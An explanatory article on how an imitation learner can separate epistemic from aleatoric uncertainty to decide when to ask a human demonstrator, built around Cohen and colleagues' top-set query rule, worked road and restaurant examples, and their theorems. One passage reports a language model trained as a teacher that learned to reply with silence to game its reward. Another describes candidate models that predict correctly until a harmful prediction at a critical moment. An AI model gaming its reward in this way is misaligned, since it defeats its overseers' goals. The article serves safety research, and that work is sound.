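# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty as the trigger for asking a human in imitation learning

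## Not knowing what a person would do, and knowing that the person varies

In imitation learning, a computer system (the imitator) learns to act by observing a person (the demonstrator). In one version of the problem, the imitator does the demonstrator's job but can hand any decision back to the demonstrator, who stays on call. The imitator then needs a rule for when to ask. Epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not having learned what the demonstrator would do, is a good reason to ask. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the demonstrator's behavior and remains even when the imitator has fully learned the demonstrator's habits, so it gives no reason to ask. The two are hard to tell apart because both can lead to exactly the same forecast of the demonstrator's next action.

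### The imitator and its option to ask

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, model imitation as a sequence of steps. Each step consists of an action, the environment's response, and a record of whether the imitator or the demonstrator picked the action. A policy gives each possible action a probability, based on everything that has happened so far. In a query, the demonstrator picks the current action, which takes effect and becomes new training data.

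Machine learning usually separates training from use. Here, training has no fixed end, and the imitator queries the demonstrator often at first and less as it learns. The environment never resets either. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a sales representative who emails potential clients and can't restart the relationship after a bad message. An imitator that queried at every step would avoid all such mistakes and match the demonstrator perfectly, but it would save the demonstrator no work.

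To learn from the answers, the imitator keeps a list of candidate policies for the demonstrator, the model class. Each candidate begins with a prior weight, which is the probability that it is the true one before any evidence comes in. After some queries, Bayes' rule turns the prior weight into a posterior weight:

$$\text{posterior weight} \;\propto\; \text{prior weight} \times \prod_{\text{queried steps}} (\text{probability the candidate gave to the choice made})$$

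The imitator multiplies each candidate's prior weight by the probabilities that candidate gave to the demonstrator's actions, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A candidate that gave high probability to what the demonstrator did gains weight, and a candidate that ruled it out drops to zero. The imitator's own actions are not evidence about the demonstrator, so it updates the weights only on steps where it asks the demonstrator and learns nothing from the others.

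### Two people at a fork in the road

Suppose the imitator drives a delivery round and each morning reaches a fork where both roads lead to the depot. The imitator is standing in for one of two people.

Person R tosses a fair coin at the fork, and the imitator knows this. Its model class contains only one candidate, "left with probability 1/2", which has weight 1.

Person D takes the same road every day, but the imitator does not know which road. Its model class has two candidates, "always left" and "always right", each with weight 1/2.

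The imitator forecasts the next action by taking a weighted average of its candidates' predictions. For R, the probability of left is 1 × 1/2 = 1/2. For D, it is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2.

Entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a probability distribution is, cannot separate the two cases either. Its formula is

$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\,\log_2 p(a)$$

where the sum runs over the possible actions. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0 bits, a 90/10 split about 0.47, and a 50/50 split 1 bit, the most that two options allow. The forecast for R has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does the forecast for D.

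The imitator now asks D, who goes left. "Always right" gave that choice a probability of zero, so it drops out. The weight of "always left" rises to 1, and the entropy of the forecast falls from 1 bit to 0, where it stays. For R, the imitator has only one candidate, whose weight is 1 both before and after the answer. A thousand answers from R would include about 500 lefts, give or take about 16, and the forecast for the following morning would still be 50/50, with an entropy of 1 bit.

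An imitator would rarely know in advance which sort of person it is imitating. If it gives the three candidates, "always left", "always right" and "fair coin", a weight of 1/3 each, its first forecast is again 50/50. If the first answer is left, the weights become 2/3, 0 and 1/3, and the probability of left rises to 5/6. If the second answer is right, only the coin remains possible, and the imitator learns nothing from further answers. If the answers are all left, the odds of "always left" against the coin double each time and reach 1,024 to 1 after ten answers. So the imitator can learn from a random person's answers as long as it is unsure that the person is random.

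### What the two words mean

Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the demonstrator's policy, and more demonstrations can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variation that would remain even if the imitator knew that policy exactly. All the doubt about D is epistemic and all the doubt about R is aleatoric. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classifiers, concludes that someone who knows the true distribution has no epistemic uncertainty, even where several outcomes remain possible. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the contrast by asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". A reader who doesn't know Swahili may be as unsure of the answer as of a coin toss, but a dictionary would remove the doubt about the word.

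"Aleatoric" comes from the Latin *alea*, a dice game, and "epistemic" from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge, as the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) explains. The distinction is much older than computing. In *The History of Emergences*, Daston (2007) reviews the philosopher Ian Hacking's argument that "probability" has meant both degree of belief and long-run frequency since about 1660. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, trace the two terms from this double meaning into risk modelling and then into machine learning. They became popular in machine learning after a run of papers in 2016 and 2017, according to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024).

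Person D resembles the coin in an older puzzle from the mathematician Laplace, which Understanding Uncertainty's *Two faces of probability* retells. The coin is biased, but nobody knows which way. The probability of heads is 1/2 as a degree of belief, but as a fact about the coin it could have many values and cannot be 1/2. Similarly, D's real probability of going left is either 0 or 1, so the 50/50 forecast describes the imitator's state of knowledge and is false as a description of D.

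Whether an uncertainty counts as epistemic or aleatoric depends on the model. Suppose that R, instead of tossing a coin, looked at the sky and went left on wet mornings and right on dry ones, in a place where half the mornings are wet. To an imitator with no information about the weather, R's choices would still look like coin tosses. An imitator with a rain sensor, and with candidate policies that use its reading, could learn the rule. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, accordingly count an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it, and Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention. A trigger can still use the split, because the imitator has to decide with the observations and candidate policies it has, and the split is definite relative to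 those.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that more data of the wrong sort may not reduce epistemic uncertainty at all. The paper's construction can be restated as a road with two forks. At the first, the person tosses a coin. At the second, the person always goes the same way, but the imitator doesn't know which. A thousand observations at the first fork leave the full bit of uncertainty about the second in place, while a single observation at the second removes it. This is a problem for an imitator that learns only from old recordings. An imitator that can query the person largely avoids it, because it asks about the fork where it is standing.

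Whether D is a case of high epistemic uncertainty depends on the definition. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider a learner that has narrowed a yes-or-no question down to two possibilities, probability 0 and probability 1, which is exactly D's situation. The uncertainty is at its maximum if it is measured by how strongly the remaining candidates disagree, but close to its minimum if it is measured by how many remain. Disagreement is the more useful measure for deciding when to ask. If two candidates contradict each other, the imitator has an even chance of doing something D would never do, whereas if a hundred candidates all predict left, it has no reason to ask.

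### Why the source of the doubt should matter

One objection to the distinction is that it doesn't change how a person should bet. *Treatment of Uncertainty*, part of a National Academies review of methods for estimating earthquake hazard, illustrates this with a coin toss. Before the toss, all the uncertainty is aleatory. After the toss, while the coin is still covered, the same amount of uncertainty is epistemic, and a rational person should bet the same way.

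That argument holds for bets, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that if an agent must decide now, the source of its doubt may be irrelevant. It fails when the agent can refuse, wait, or gather information. A gambler would pay to look under the hand covering a tossed coin, but before the toss there is nothing to see. Similarly, a query to a human is worth making only if the answer can resolve some of the agent's doubt.

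The imitator of Cohen and colleagues aims to pick actions from the same distribution as the demonstrator, so that events unfold much as they would have with the demonstrator in charge. To imitate R perfectly, it should toss a coin of its own. A 50/50 forecast of R's action is therefore correct, even though it has the highest possible entropy and would look like a failure if the goal were to find the single best answer, as it is in much of machine learning.

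Their worked example shows how an imitator can fail by always choosing its best guess. An employee of an expensive travel agency chooses features of restaurants for fussy clients, such as a Michelin star or many vegetarian dishes. She deliberately varies her choices because many clients want variety, but she works by intuition and could not write down the probabilities she uses. A client quits once the record of recommendations is more than 100 times as likely under some other mix of tastes as under the client's own. If a client wants a starred restaurant two nights in three, an imitator that always recommends a star will agree with the employee 2/3 of the time, while one that recommends a star with probability 2/3 will agree only 5/9 of the time. The first imitator still loses the client, because each starred recommendation is 1.5 times as likely under "always a star" as under "two nights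 in three", and twelve in a row bring the ratio to about 130.

### Two ways to get it wrong

Suppose the imitator queries whenever the entropy of its forecast exceeds half a bit. After asking D once, it knows the road and stops asking, but it keeps asking R every morning because R's answers never lower the entropy. The imitator mistakes the randomness in R's choices for its own ignorance.

This does no harm at the fork, because R makes the choice and each road comes up as often as it would have anyway. Asking a person who chooses at random is always safe in this sense, but once the imitator knows how the person varies, it learns nothing from the answers. The only drawback is that the queries take up the person's time. Suppose a round has ten forks, and the driver tosses a coin at nine of them and has a fixed but unknown preference at the tenth. The half-bit rule then produces 10 queries on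 the first day and 9 on every day after that, which makes 3,286 over a year, and the imitator learns something from only one of them.

Experiments in active learning, where a system chooses which examples a person should label, support the same conclusion. *Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling* (2019) proposed choosing examples by epistemic uncertainty and reported promising results. Gruber and colleagues cite later work in which this method beat choosing at random or by entropy, while labels for examples with high aleatoric uncertainty did not help. The labels in these studies are only used to train a model, and nobody acts on them at the time, so the evidence is relevant to the waste but not to safety.

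The opposite error is to mistake ignorance about a person for randomness in that person's behavior. An imitator that treats its 50/50 forecast as a description of how D behaves will choose at random at the fork and, on half of all mornings, take a road that D never takes. It won't improve with practice, because its own choices give it no evidence about D, so the two weights stay at 1/2. The chance that it takes the right road ten mornings in a row is 1 in 1,024.

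How much harm a wrong turn does depends on why D avoids that road. D may avoid it out of habit, or because it has a bridge that cannot carry a loaded truck. Cohen and colleagues argue that when a demonstrator gives an action a probability of zero, there might be an arbitrarily good reason for it, and the forecast does not show that reason. A needless query interrupts the driver once, while the harm from a needless guess has no such limit, especially where nothing resets. An imitator should therefore err towards asking, though a driver who has to answer nine pointless questions a day will probably not put up with it for long.

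Moving the threshold doesn't help. The forecasts for R and D both have an entropy of exactly 1 bit, so any rule based only on entropy will ask both or neither on the first morning. But R's forecast comes from a single candidate policy that gives left a probability of 1/2, while D's combines two candidates, one that gives left a probability of 0 and one that gives it 1. To tell these cases apart, a trigger has to use the candidates themselves. It could check whether the candidates with enough posterior weight to take seriously (the top set) disagree, or compute how many bits the next answer is expected to reveal about which candidate is true (the mutual information).

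## Asking when the most probable models of the human disagree

In Cohen and colleagues' design, the imitator acts alone with a probability that depends on how closely the models in the top set agree about how likely each action is. It queries the demonstrator with the remaining probability. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes this as refusing to act under Knightian uncertainty about the human, meaning ignorance of situations for which the system has no learned model.

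### From posterior weights to a query probability

To find the top set, the imitator ranks the candidates by posterior weight, from heaviest to lightest. If $w_n$ is the weight of the candidate in place $n$, that candidate belongs to the top set when

$$w_n \;\ge\; \alpha\,(w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n)$$

The top set contains each candidate whose weight is at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and every candidate ranked above it. The heaviest candidate always qualifies, because its share is 1. If one candidate fails, every lower-ranked one fails too, because it weighs no more and its share is taken of a larger sum. The $n$th candidate's share is at most $1/n$, so the top set has at most 1/α members, or 100 when α is 0.01.

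*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) used an earlier, different rule for choosing which models to keep. Its reward-seeking agent adds models of the world, starting with the most probable, until they cover a fixed share of the posterior, such as 95%, and then plans for the worst of them. If three models have posterior weights of 0.96, 0.025 and 0.015, a 95% share includes only the first. The newer condition with an α of 0.01 keeps all three, so a model with a few percent of the weight can still cause a query.

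For each action $a$, the imitator now looks up the lowest probability that any policy $\pi$ in the top set gives it:

$$m(a) = \min_{\pi \,\in\, \text{top set}} \pi(a)$$

It takes action $a$ by itself with probability $m(a)$. If the policies in the top set agree exactly, these minimum probabilities add up to 1. If they disagree, the sum is smaller, and the shortfall is the query probability:

$$q = 1 - \sum_a m(a)$$

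For person D, "always right" gives left a probability of 0, and "always left" gives right a probability of 0. Both minimums are 0, so the query probability is 1. The forecast for person R is the same, but the only candidate gives each road a probability of 1/2. The minimums add up to 1, so the imitator tosses its own coin without asking.

*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), the forum post in which Cohen and colleagues announced their work, recommends asking for help "when plausible stochastic models disagree about probabilities". The title refers to the worry that a candidate might predict a person correctly for long enough to gain weight, then make a harmful prediction at a critical moment. Suppose one candidate is "always left" and another is "left for 999 mornings, then right". They agree for 999 mornings, so a query could not separate them and the imitator makes none.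 On the 1,000th morning both minimums are 0, so it asks. Queries can therefore become very rare and still occur when they matter.

### A worked example

Suppose a demonstrator chooses repeatedly between A and B. The model class has three candidates, which assign A probabilities of 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They start with equal weights, and α is 0.01.

| Answers so far | Weights of the candidates 1/3, 2/3 and 1 | Minimum for A | Minimum for B | Query probability | Entropy of the average forecast |
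|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0.92 bits |
| A | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0.76 bits |
| A, A | 1/14, 4/14, 9/14 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0.59 bits |
| A, A, B | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.99 bits |
| 20 A and 10 B | 0.001, 0.999, 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.92 bits |

At the start, all three candidates are in the top set. The lowest probability that any of them assigns to A is 1/3, and the lowest for B is 0, because one candidate never chooses it. The imitator therefore picks A with probability 1/3, never picks B without asking, and asks with probability 2/3. The first two answers change the weights but remove no candidate from the top set, so the query probability stays at 2/3.

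The first B eliminates the candidate that always chooses A. The other two have weights of 1/3 and 2/3, and the lowest probability they assign to each action is now 1/3. The imitator picks A, picks B or asks, each with probability 1/3.

From here on, each A doubles the odds of the 2/3 candidate against the 1/3 candidate, and each B halves them. After 20 A's and 10 B's, the odds are 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. The 1/3 candidate's weight is then about 0.001, which is below α, so it is no longer in the top set. With only one candidate left, there can be no disagreement, and the queries stop. The 1/3 candidate would have left the top set as soon as the A's outnumbered the B's by seven. If the demonstrator chooses A two times in three, reaching that lead takes about 21 answers on average.

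A demonstrator who chooses A two times in three has an entropy of 0.918 bits throughout. The first and last rows of the table show almost the same entropy, but the imitator asks two times in three in the first row and never in the last. An imitator that asked whenever entropy exceeded half a bit would ask at every step in the table and every step afterwards.

Once the query probability reaches 0 in this example, it stays there, because the imitator learns only by asking. If an unlucky run of answers had pushed the true candidate out of the top set, the mistake would be permanent. A small α protects against this. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true policy stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight.

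### What the minimum buys

Let $d(a)$ be the probability that the demonstrator takes action $a$. The action can come about in two ways. The imitator may pick it, with probability $m(a)$, or it may ask and have the demonstrator pick it, with probability $q \times d(a)$. If the demonstrator's true policy is in the top set, then $m(a)$ cannot be larger than $d(a)$, since it is the lowest value in a group that includes $d(a)$. It follows that

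$$m(a) + q\,d(a) \;\le\; d(a) + q\,d(a) \;=\; (1+q)\,d(a)$$

At any step, no action is more than $1+q$ times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator in charge. Since $q$ is at most 1, this factor is at most 2.

The fourth row of the table shows that this limit can be reached. If the 2/3 candidate is the true one, B happens with probability 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 4/9, while the demonstrator alone would choose it with probability 1/3. The ratio is 4/3, exactly $1+q$.

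An action that the demonstrator never takes has $d(a) = 0$, so its total probability is also 0. If D never uses the road over the weak bridge, the imitator never uses it either, even on the first morning, before it has learned anything. Averaging the candidates does not guarantee this. In the first row of the table, the average forecast for B is 1/3, even though the demonstrator may be someone who never chooses B.

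A system that optimizes for something can exploit that leftover probability. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied a common safety measure, which trains an AI system to earn reward but penalizes it for straying from a model that predicts human behavior. They trained a language model to play a teacher and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. A fixed budget limited how far the whole conversation could stray from the original model. With the larger of two budgets, the teacher learned to say nothing, since an empty reply from the student earned a steady neutral score. The smaller budget still pushed the teacher towards silence. That budget roughly allows behavior that the original model would show once in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues doubt that real teachers repeatedly answer students with silence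 even that often.

They propose using the minimum over the top set as the reference model instead. If the true policy is in the top set, a system kept within a finite budget of this reference model can't take an action that the demonstrator never takes. The experiment supports their criticism of the usual reference model but doesn't test the proposed replacement, which they had no way to compute for a language model.

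### A simulated travel agency

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on their travel agency employee example. For each of three clients, a candidate policy specifies how often a restaurant should have each of four features, and each frequency is 1/3, 2/3 or 1. With twelve frequencies to set, there are 3¹², or 531,441, candidate policies. Each run lasted 32,768 steps with an α of 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 random seeds, the imitator made an average of 486.75 ± 52.63 queries per run, and no client ever quit.

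The imitator queried the employee on about 1.5% of all steps, but this figure makes it look slightly more independent than it was. On average, five steps in eight contain no client request, and all candidates agree that there is nothing to do. Requests arrive on about 12,300 steps, and the imitator queried the employee on about 4% of those. In the run that Cohen and colleagues describe in detail, every client wants some variety, and the employee's choices for each client have an entropy of well over half a bit. The half-bit rule would therefore have sent all 12,300 requests to her, about 25 times as many as the imitator did.

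Cohen and colleagues also show the imitator's state at step 1,000 of this run. Client 2 always wants a Michelin star and a photogenic restaurant, wants plenty of vegetarian dishes two times in three, and wants unfamiliar local specialties one time in three. The most probable candidate, which is also the true one, therefore gives a probability of 1/3 × 1 × 2/3 × 1, or 0.222, to a photogenic restaurant with a star but without the vegetarian dishes or local specialties. A rival candidate that puts the probability of local specialties at 2/3 gives this combination only 0.111. The rival's weight is about 1 in 4 million, but that is far above α, so it is still in the top set. The imitator therefore picks the combination by itself with a probability of 0.111, half the true figure.

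A candidate that also had the Michelin star at 2/3 would lower the figure further, to 0.074. But its weight is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, just under α, so it has no effect.

The same calculation for all sixteen combinations of features gives a query probability of about 0.63 for this client. By that point the imitator has had 44 answers about the client and puts more than 99.999% of its weight on the right description. It still asks more often than not, because an α of 10⁻¹⁴ keeps even very unlikely descriptions in consideration. The simulation shows that such extreme caution can still be practical over a long run. But the simulated employee matches one of the 531,441 candidate descriptions by construction, so the simulation can't show how the imitator would cope with a person whom none of them describes.

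### How fast the queries fade

The formal results use one constant, which combines the number of actions $|\mathcal{A}|$, the chosen α and the prior weight $w$ of the demonstrator's true policy:

$$s = |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

Theorem 1 limits the query probabilities $q_t$ over the imitator's whole lifetime:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} q_t^3\right] \le s$$

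The expected sum of the cubed query probabilities over infinitely many steps is finite, so the query probability must shrink towards 0. The theorem still allows infinitely many queries, though they make up a shrinking share of the steps. For example, if the query probability at step $t$ were $1/\sqrt{t}$, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the imitator would make about 200 queries in the first 10,000 steps and about 2,000 in the first million.

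The cube arises because the imitator sees the demonstrator's choice only when it asks. In ordinary prediction, where the learner sees every outcome, Cohen and colleagues show that the squares of the disagreement within the top set have a finite expected sum. A candidate with a substantial share of the weight cannot keep contradicting the truth, because each contradiction lowers its weight. The imitator asks with probability $q$, and the disagreement is also $q$, so the proof can bound $q \times q^2$ rather than $q^2$.

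Theorem 3 turns this into a statement about accuracy. Let $E$ be the event that the true policy never leaves the top set, and let α be smaller than $w$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\Big(\sum_a |m_t(a) - d_t(a)|\Big)^3 \,\Big|\, E\right] \le \frac{s}{1-\alpha/w}$$

The inner sum is the gap between the probabilities with which the imitator acts without asking and the demonstrator's own probabilities. As long as the true model is in the top set, $m(a)$ is at most $d(a)$ for every action, so the gaps add up to $1 - \sum_a m(a)$, which is the query probability. The query probability therefore measures the imitator's error directly, and when it is close to zero, the imitator acts almost exactly as the demonstrator would.

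These limits are extremely loose numerically. For the travel agency, $s$ is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the run had only 32,768 steps, so Theorem 1 would have allowed a query at every step. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α unfortunate and do not know whether a better proof could improve it.

Some dependence on the prior weight is unavoidable. Take 100 equally weighted candidates, one of which is the true policy "always left". Suppose each of the other 99 also predicts left except on one morning, a different morning for each. Then only one candidate disagrees each morning, and the imitator needs 99 queries to remove them all. If half of the remaining candidates were wrong each morning, about seven queries would be enough. In the comments under the forum post, one reader used a similar case to argue that the number of queries could grow in proportion to $1/w$, which might be astronomically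 large for a detailed model of a human. One of the paper's authors agreed about the worst case but found it far-fetched, since most wrong candidates would fail early and together. The reader replied that a safety theorem ought then to include that argument. Both points seem right, because the number of queries in practice depends on how the wrong candidates' mistakes are distributed over time, and the theorem assumes nothing about that.

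### Unlikely events stay unlikely

A one-step limit of $1+q$ still allows small excesses to build up. If the query probability stayed at 1/3 for ten steps, a given sequence of ten choices could become up to (4/3)¹⁰, or about 18, times as likely as under the demonstrator. Theorem 5 deals with whole sequences of events. Let $B$ be some bad event within the first $t$ steps, and let $p$ be its probability if the demonstrator acted the whole time. With the imitator running, and with natural logarithms,

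$$P(B \text{ and } E) \;\le\; \frac{t^2 s}{\left(\log\dfrac{t^2 s}{27p} \;-\; 3\log\log\!\left(1+\dfrac{(t^2 s)^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^3}$$

As $p$ goes to 0, so does the right-hand side, but very slowly, roughly as the inverse cube of $\log(1/p)$. The theorem assumes what Cohen and colleagues call fairness, meaning that neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts differently to an action depending on who chose it. Earlier theory assumed a bounded loss, but this theorem holds however bad $B$ is.

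The slow rate makes the formula nearly useless for planning. In the example with A and B, over 100 steps, the right-hand side falls below 1 only if $p$ is less than about 10⁻⁵¹⁶⁰. The one-step limit gives a much stronger bound for a typical history. If the query probabilities along a history add up to 21, the history is at most e²¹, or about 1.3 billion, times as likely under the imitator as under the demonstrator. A bad event made up of such histories, with a $p$ of 10⁻¹², therefore has a probability of at most about 0.001 under the imitator. The general theorem is much weaker because Theorem 1 limits the queries only on average, so the proof has to cover the possibility that the rare histories in which something terrible happens are also those in which the imitator keeps asking for an unusually long time.

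### A demonstrator outside the model class

All of these guarantees depend on realizability, the assumption that the demonstrator's true policy is in the model class. Cohen and colleagues name this assumption as a main weakness of their results, along with the need for a good α.

The rule can fail when no candidate matches the demonstrator. In the worked example, this happens if the demonstrator always chooses A, because B leads over the weak bridge, but the candidate that always chooses A is removed, leaving only 1/3 and 2/3. After seven answers, all A, the 2/3 candidate leads by 128 to 1 and the other drops out of the top set, so the query probability falls to 0. From then on the imitator drives over the bridge on one morning in three and never asks again. Both candidates put the probability of A too low, and the rule can't detect this shared error because it triggers a query only when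 candidates in the top set disagree.

A very large model class makes this less likely. Cohen and colleagues suggest the class of all programs that compute a policy in linear time, with the prior weight halving for each additional bit of program length. In a forum post, they add that the imitator can be bigger than the person it models. But in the paper they accept that no computational model will match a real demonstrator exactly. They think it plausible that if the best approximation in the class rarely causes a certain kind of harm, the imitator will rarely cause it either, though they have no proof. In later work, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues still assume that the true distribution is in their class. Ebtekar and Cohen study an agent that learns about its environment and defers to a mentor when its expected reward drops too low, and they too assume that the true environment is in their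 class.

### A model class with no room for chance

If the imitator considers only deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same circumstances, realizability fails for any demonstrator whose actions vary by chance. The imitator then cannot distinguish its own ignorance from chance variation in the demonstrator's actions.

Suppose the imitator stands in for person R and its only candidate models are "always left" and "always right". It asks R on the first morning. If R goes left, the weight of "always right" drops to zero, so the query probability also falls to zero and the imitator goes left every day from then on. If it did ask again and R went right, both models would have zero weight, and the weights could not be rescaled to sum to one as Bayes' rule requires.

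A richer deterministic class fails in the opposite way. Over six mornings there are 64 possible sequences of lefts and rights. Suppose each is a candidate with weight 1/64, which is enough to put all of them in the top set when α is 0.01. Every morning, half of the surviving candidates predict left and half predict right, so the query probability is 1. Each answer eliminates half of them, so only one candidate remains after six answers, when there are no more mornings to predict. A class that covers more mornings only adds more queries. Relative to these candidates, every coin toss is an unknown fact about R, so the imitator keeps asking even though the answers don't help it predict the next day.

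Some earlier theory came close to making this assumption. According to Cohen and colleagues, Syed and Schapire's 2010 analysis of imitation requires that some deterministic policy do about as well as the demonstrator. They point out that if the demonstrator is truly random, a learner cannot discard a candidate after one wrong prediction. It has to weigh probabilities over many answers, as in the example with A and B, where the learner needed a lead of seven to drop the rival.

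The difference also affects how many queries the imitator needs. In the forum discussion, a commenter sketched a rule for deterministic humans with two possible actions. The imitator acts when the surviving candidates for one action clearly outweigh those for the other, and asks when they are nearly balanced. Early on, each query then removes about half of the surviving weight, so few queries are needed. The commenter expected the extension to random humans to be mostly a technicality, but one of the paper's authors was less sure. A list of zeros and ones that tends to 0 must eventually be all zeros, but a list of probabilities that tends to 0, such as $1/\sqrt{t}$, can still have an infinite sum. Theorem 1 does not exclude this example.

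### The cost of keeping every candidate

Even when the model class is good enough, nobody can run the full version of this imitator in practice. If the candidates are all linear-time programs, the calculation is possible in principle, but the imitator would have to track the weights of an enormous number of programs and compute the predictions of every one in the top set. The travel agency example was manageable because its half-million candidates split into twelve independent frequencies, each with three possible values.

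In the forum discussion, several commenters doubted that practical machine learning would ever work this way. Standard training searches for one model that fits the data well and doesn't identify the next-best ones, and one commenter noted that an efficient system would probably run a single hypothesis most of the time. If running all the top models multiplies the computation per decision by the number of models, a developer has a strong reason to keep only the most probable one.

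Cohen, Bengio and colleagues call it an open question how to approximate the rule with a reasonable amount of computation. Several networks trained on the same task could stand in for the top set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities.

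## Choosing how improbable a model may be and still prompt a question

The only number the designers choose in the top-set rule is α. Lowering α can add candidates to the top set but never removes any, so for the same history of answers it can only raise the query probability. A small α therefore takes more of the demonstrator's time, but a large α can exclude the true policy, and the remaining candidates may then agree on an action the demonstrator would never take.

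### What a smaller α costs

Take again the demonstrator who picks A two times in three and B otherwise. Suppose the imitator considers only two candidate models, one that gives A a probability of 1/3 and one that gives it 2/3, and each starts with a weight of 1/2. The imitator asks one time in three until one answer is far enough ahead of the other that a candidate's weight falls below α, and then it stops asking.

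| α | Lead that removes the other candidate | Average number of queries | Chance of losing the true candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 answers | 3.6 | 1 in 5 |
| 0.1 | 4 answers | 10.6 | 1 in 17 |
| 0.01 | 7 answers | 20.7 | 1 in 129 |
| 0.0001 | 14 answers | 42 | 1 in 16,385 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 27 answers | 81 | 1 in 134 million |

With an α of 0.3, the true candidate drops out as soon as the B's outnumber the A's by two. From then on, the imitator picks A one time in three, half as often as it should, and its query probability is 0. Nothing in its calculations distinguishes this from success, since in both cases only one candidate is left and there is no disagreement to prompt a query.

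Lowering α from 0.01 to 10⁻⁸ makes this failure about a million times rarer and takes only four times as many queries. The increase is this small because every answer is evidence for one candidate against the other. A low α can require many more queries when candidates almost never disagree with the true model, because no answer distinguishes them from it until they do. Each of these candidates may then cause its own query, and with an α of 10⁻⁸ the top set can hold up to 100 million of them.

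### How small is small enough

Cohen and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that the true policy stays in the top set forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$, where $w$ is its prior weight. The proof tracks the inverse of the true policy's posterior weight. In the example above, this inverse starts at 2. After an A, which has probability 2/3, the true policy's weight rises to 2/3 and the inverse falls to 1.5. After a B, the weight falls to 1/3 and the inverse rises to 3. The average is 2/3 × 1.5 + 1/3 × 3 = 2, the same as the starting value.

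The same thing happens in general. Let $v$ be the true policy's current weight, $d(a)$ the probability it gives to action $a$, and $f(a)$ the imitator's average forecast. If the demonstrator chooses $a$, Bayes' rule changes the weight to $v\,d(a)/f(a)$. The expected inverse after a query is therefore

$$\sum_{a:\,d(a)>0} d(a)\,\frac{f(a)}{v\,d(a)} \;=\; \frac{1}{v}\sum_{a:\,d(a)>0} f(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{v}$$

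So the inverse never rises on average, and it doesn't change on steps without a query. It behaves like the money of a gambler whose games are fair or worse. A gambler who starts with 2 coins reaches 100 with a probability of at most 2/100, however long he plays. The inverse starts at $1/w$, and the true policy can leave the top set only if the inverse climbs past $1/\alpha$, which has a probability of at most $1/w$ divided by $1/\alpha$, or $\alpha/w$. For an $\alpha$ of 0.01 and a $w$ of 1/2, this bound is 2%, while the actual figure in the table is 0.8%.

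To choose α, the designers multiply $w$ by the failure chance they can accept. If $w$ is one in a million and they accept a 1% chance of ever losing the true policy, α must be 10⁻⁶ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁸. The 1% covers the imitator's entire run, so a longer run doesn't require a lower α. If α is at least $w$, the theorem gives no guarantee. Cohen and colleagues recommend an α a few orders of magnitude below $w$.

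### The theoretical limit on queries is no guide

Designers would also like to know how many queries a given α will lead to, but the theory is of little help. It limits the expected number of queries in $t$ steps to $t^{2/3}s^{1/3}$, where $s$ is the constant from Theorem 1. In the simulated travel agency, $w$ was 1/531,441, so an α of about 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ would have limited the chance of ever losing the true policy to 1%. Cohen and colleagues used 10⁻¹⁴, which limited it to 1 in 188 million. The imitator needed about 487 queries, though Theorem 1 would have allowed one at every step.

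The limit is even more misleading about the effect of changing α. Since $s$ grows with the inverse cube of α, dividing α by ten makes $s$ a thousand times larger and the limit ten times larger. In the example with two candidates, the same change adds only about ten queries. A designer who relied on the formula would conclude that caution requires far too many queries and pick too large an α, which is the dangerous mistake. Because α has to stay below $w$, the constant $s$ also grows with the fourth power of $1/w$, a worst-case dependence that Cohen and colleagues list as a weakness of their approach.

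The 487 queries also don't reliably predict how many other model classes would need. In the travel agency, the answers about a client steadily give evidence against every wrong description of that client's tastes. A class full of candidate models that err only once in a thousand steps could need far more queries.

### Why nobody knows the prior weight of the truth

The rule for setting α depends on $w$, the weight that the designers' prior gives to the true policy. The designers can look up the weight of any candidate policy, but they need imitation learning because they don't know which candidate is the true one. Cohen and colleagues say they can't offer general guidance on estimating $w$, because it depends entirely on the prior.

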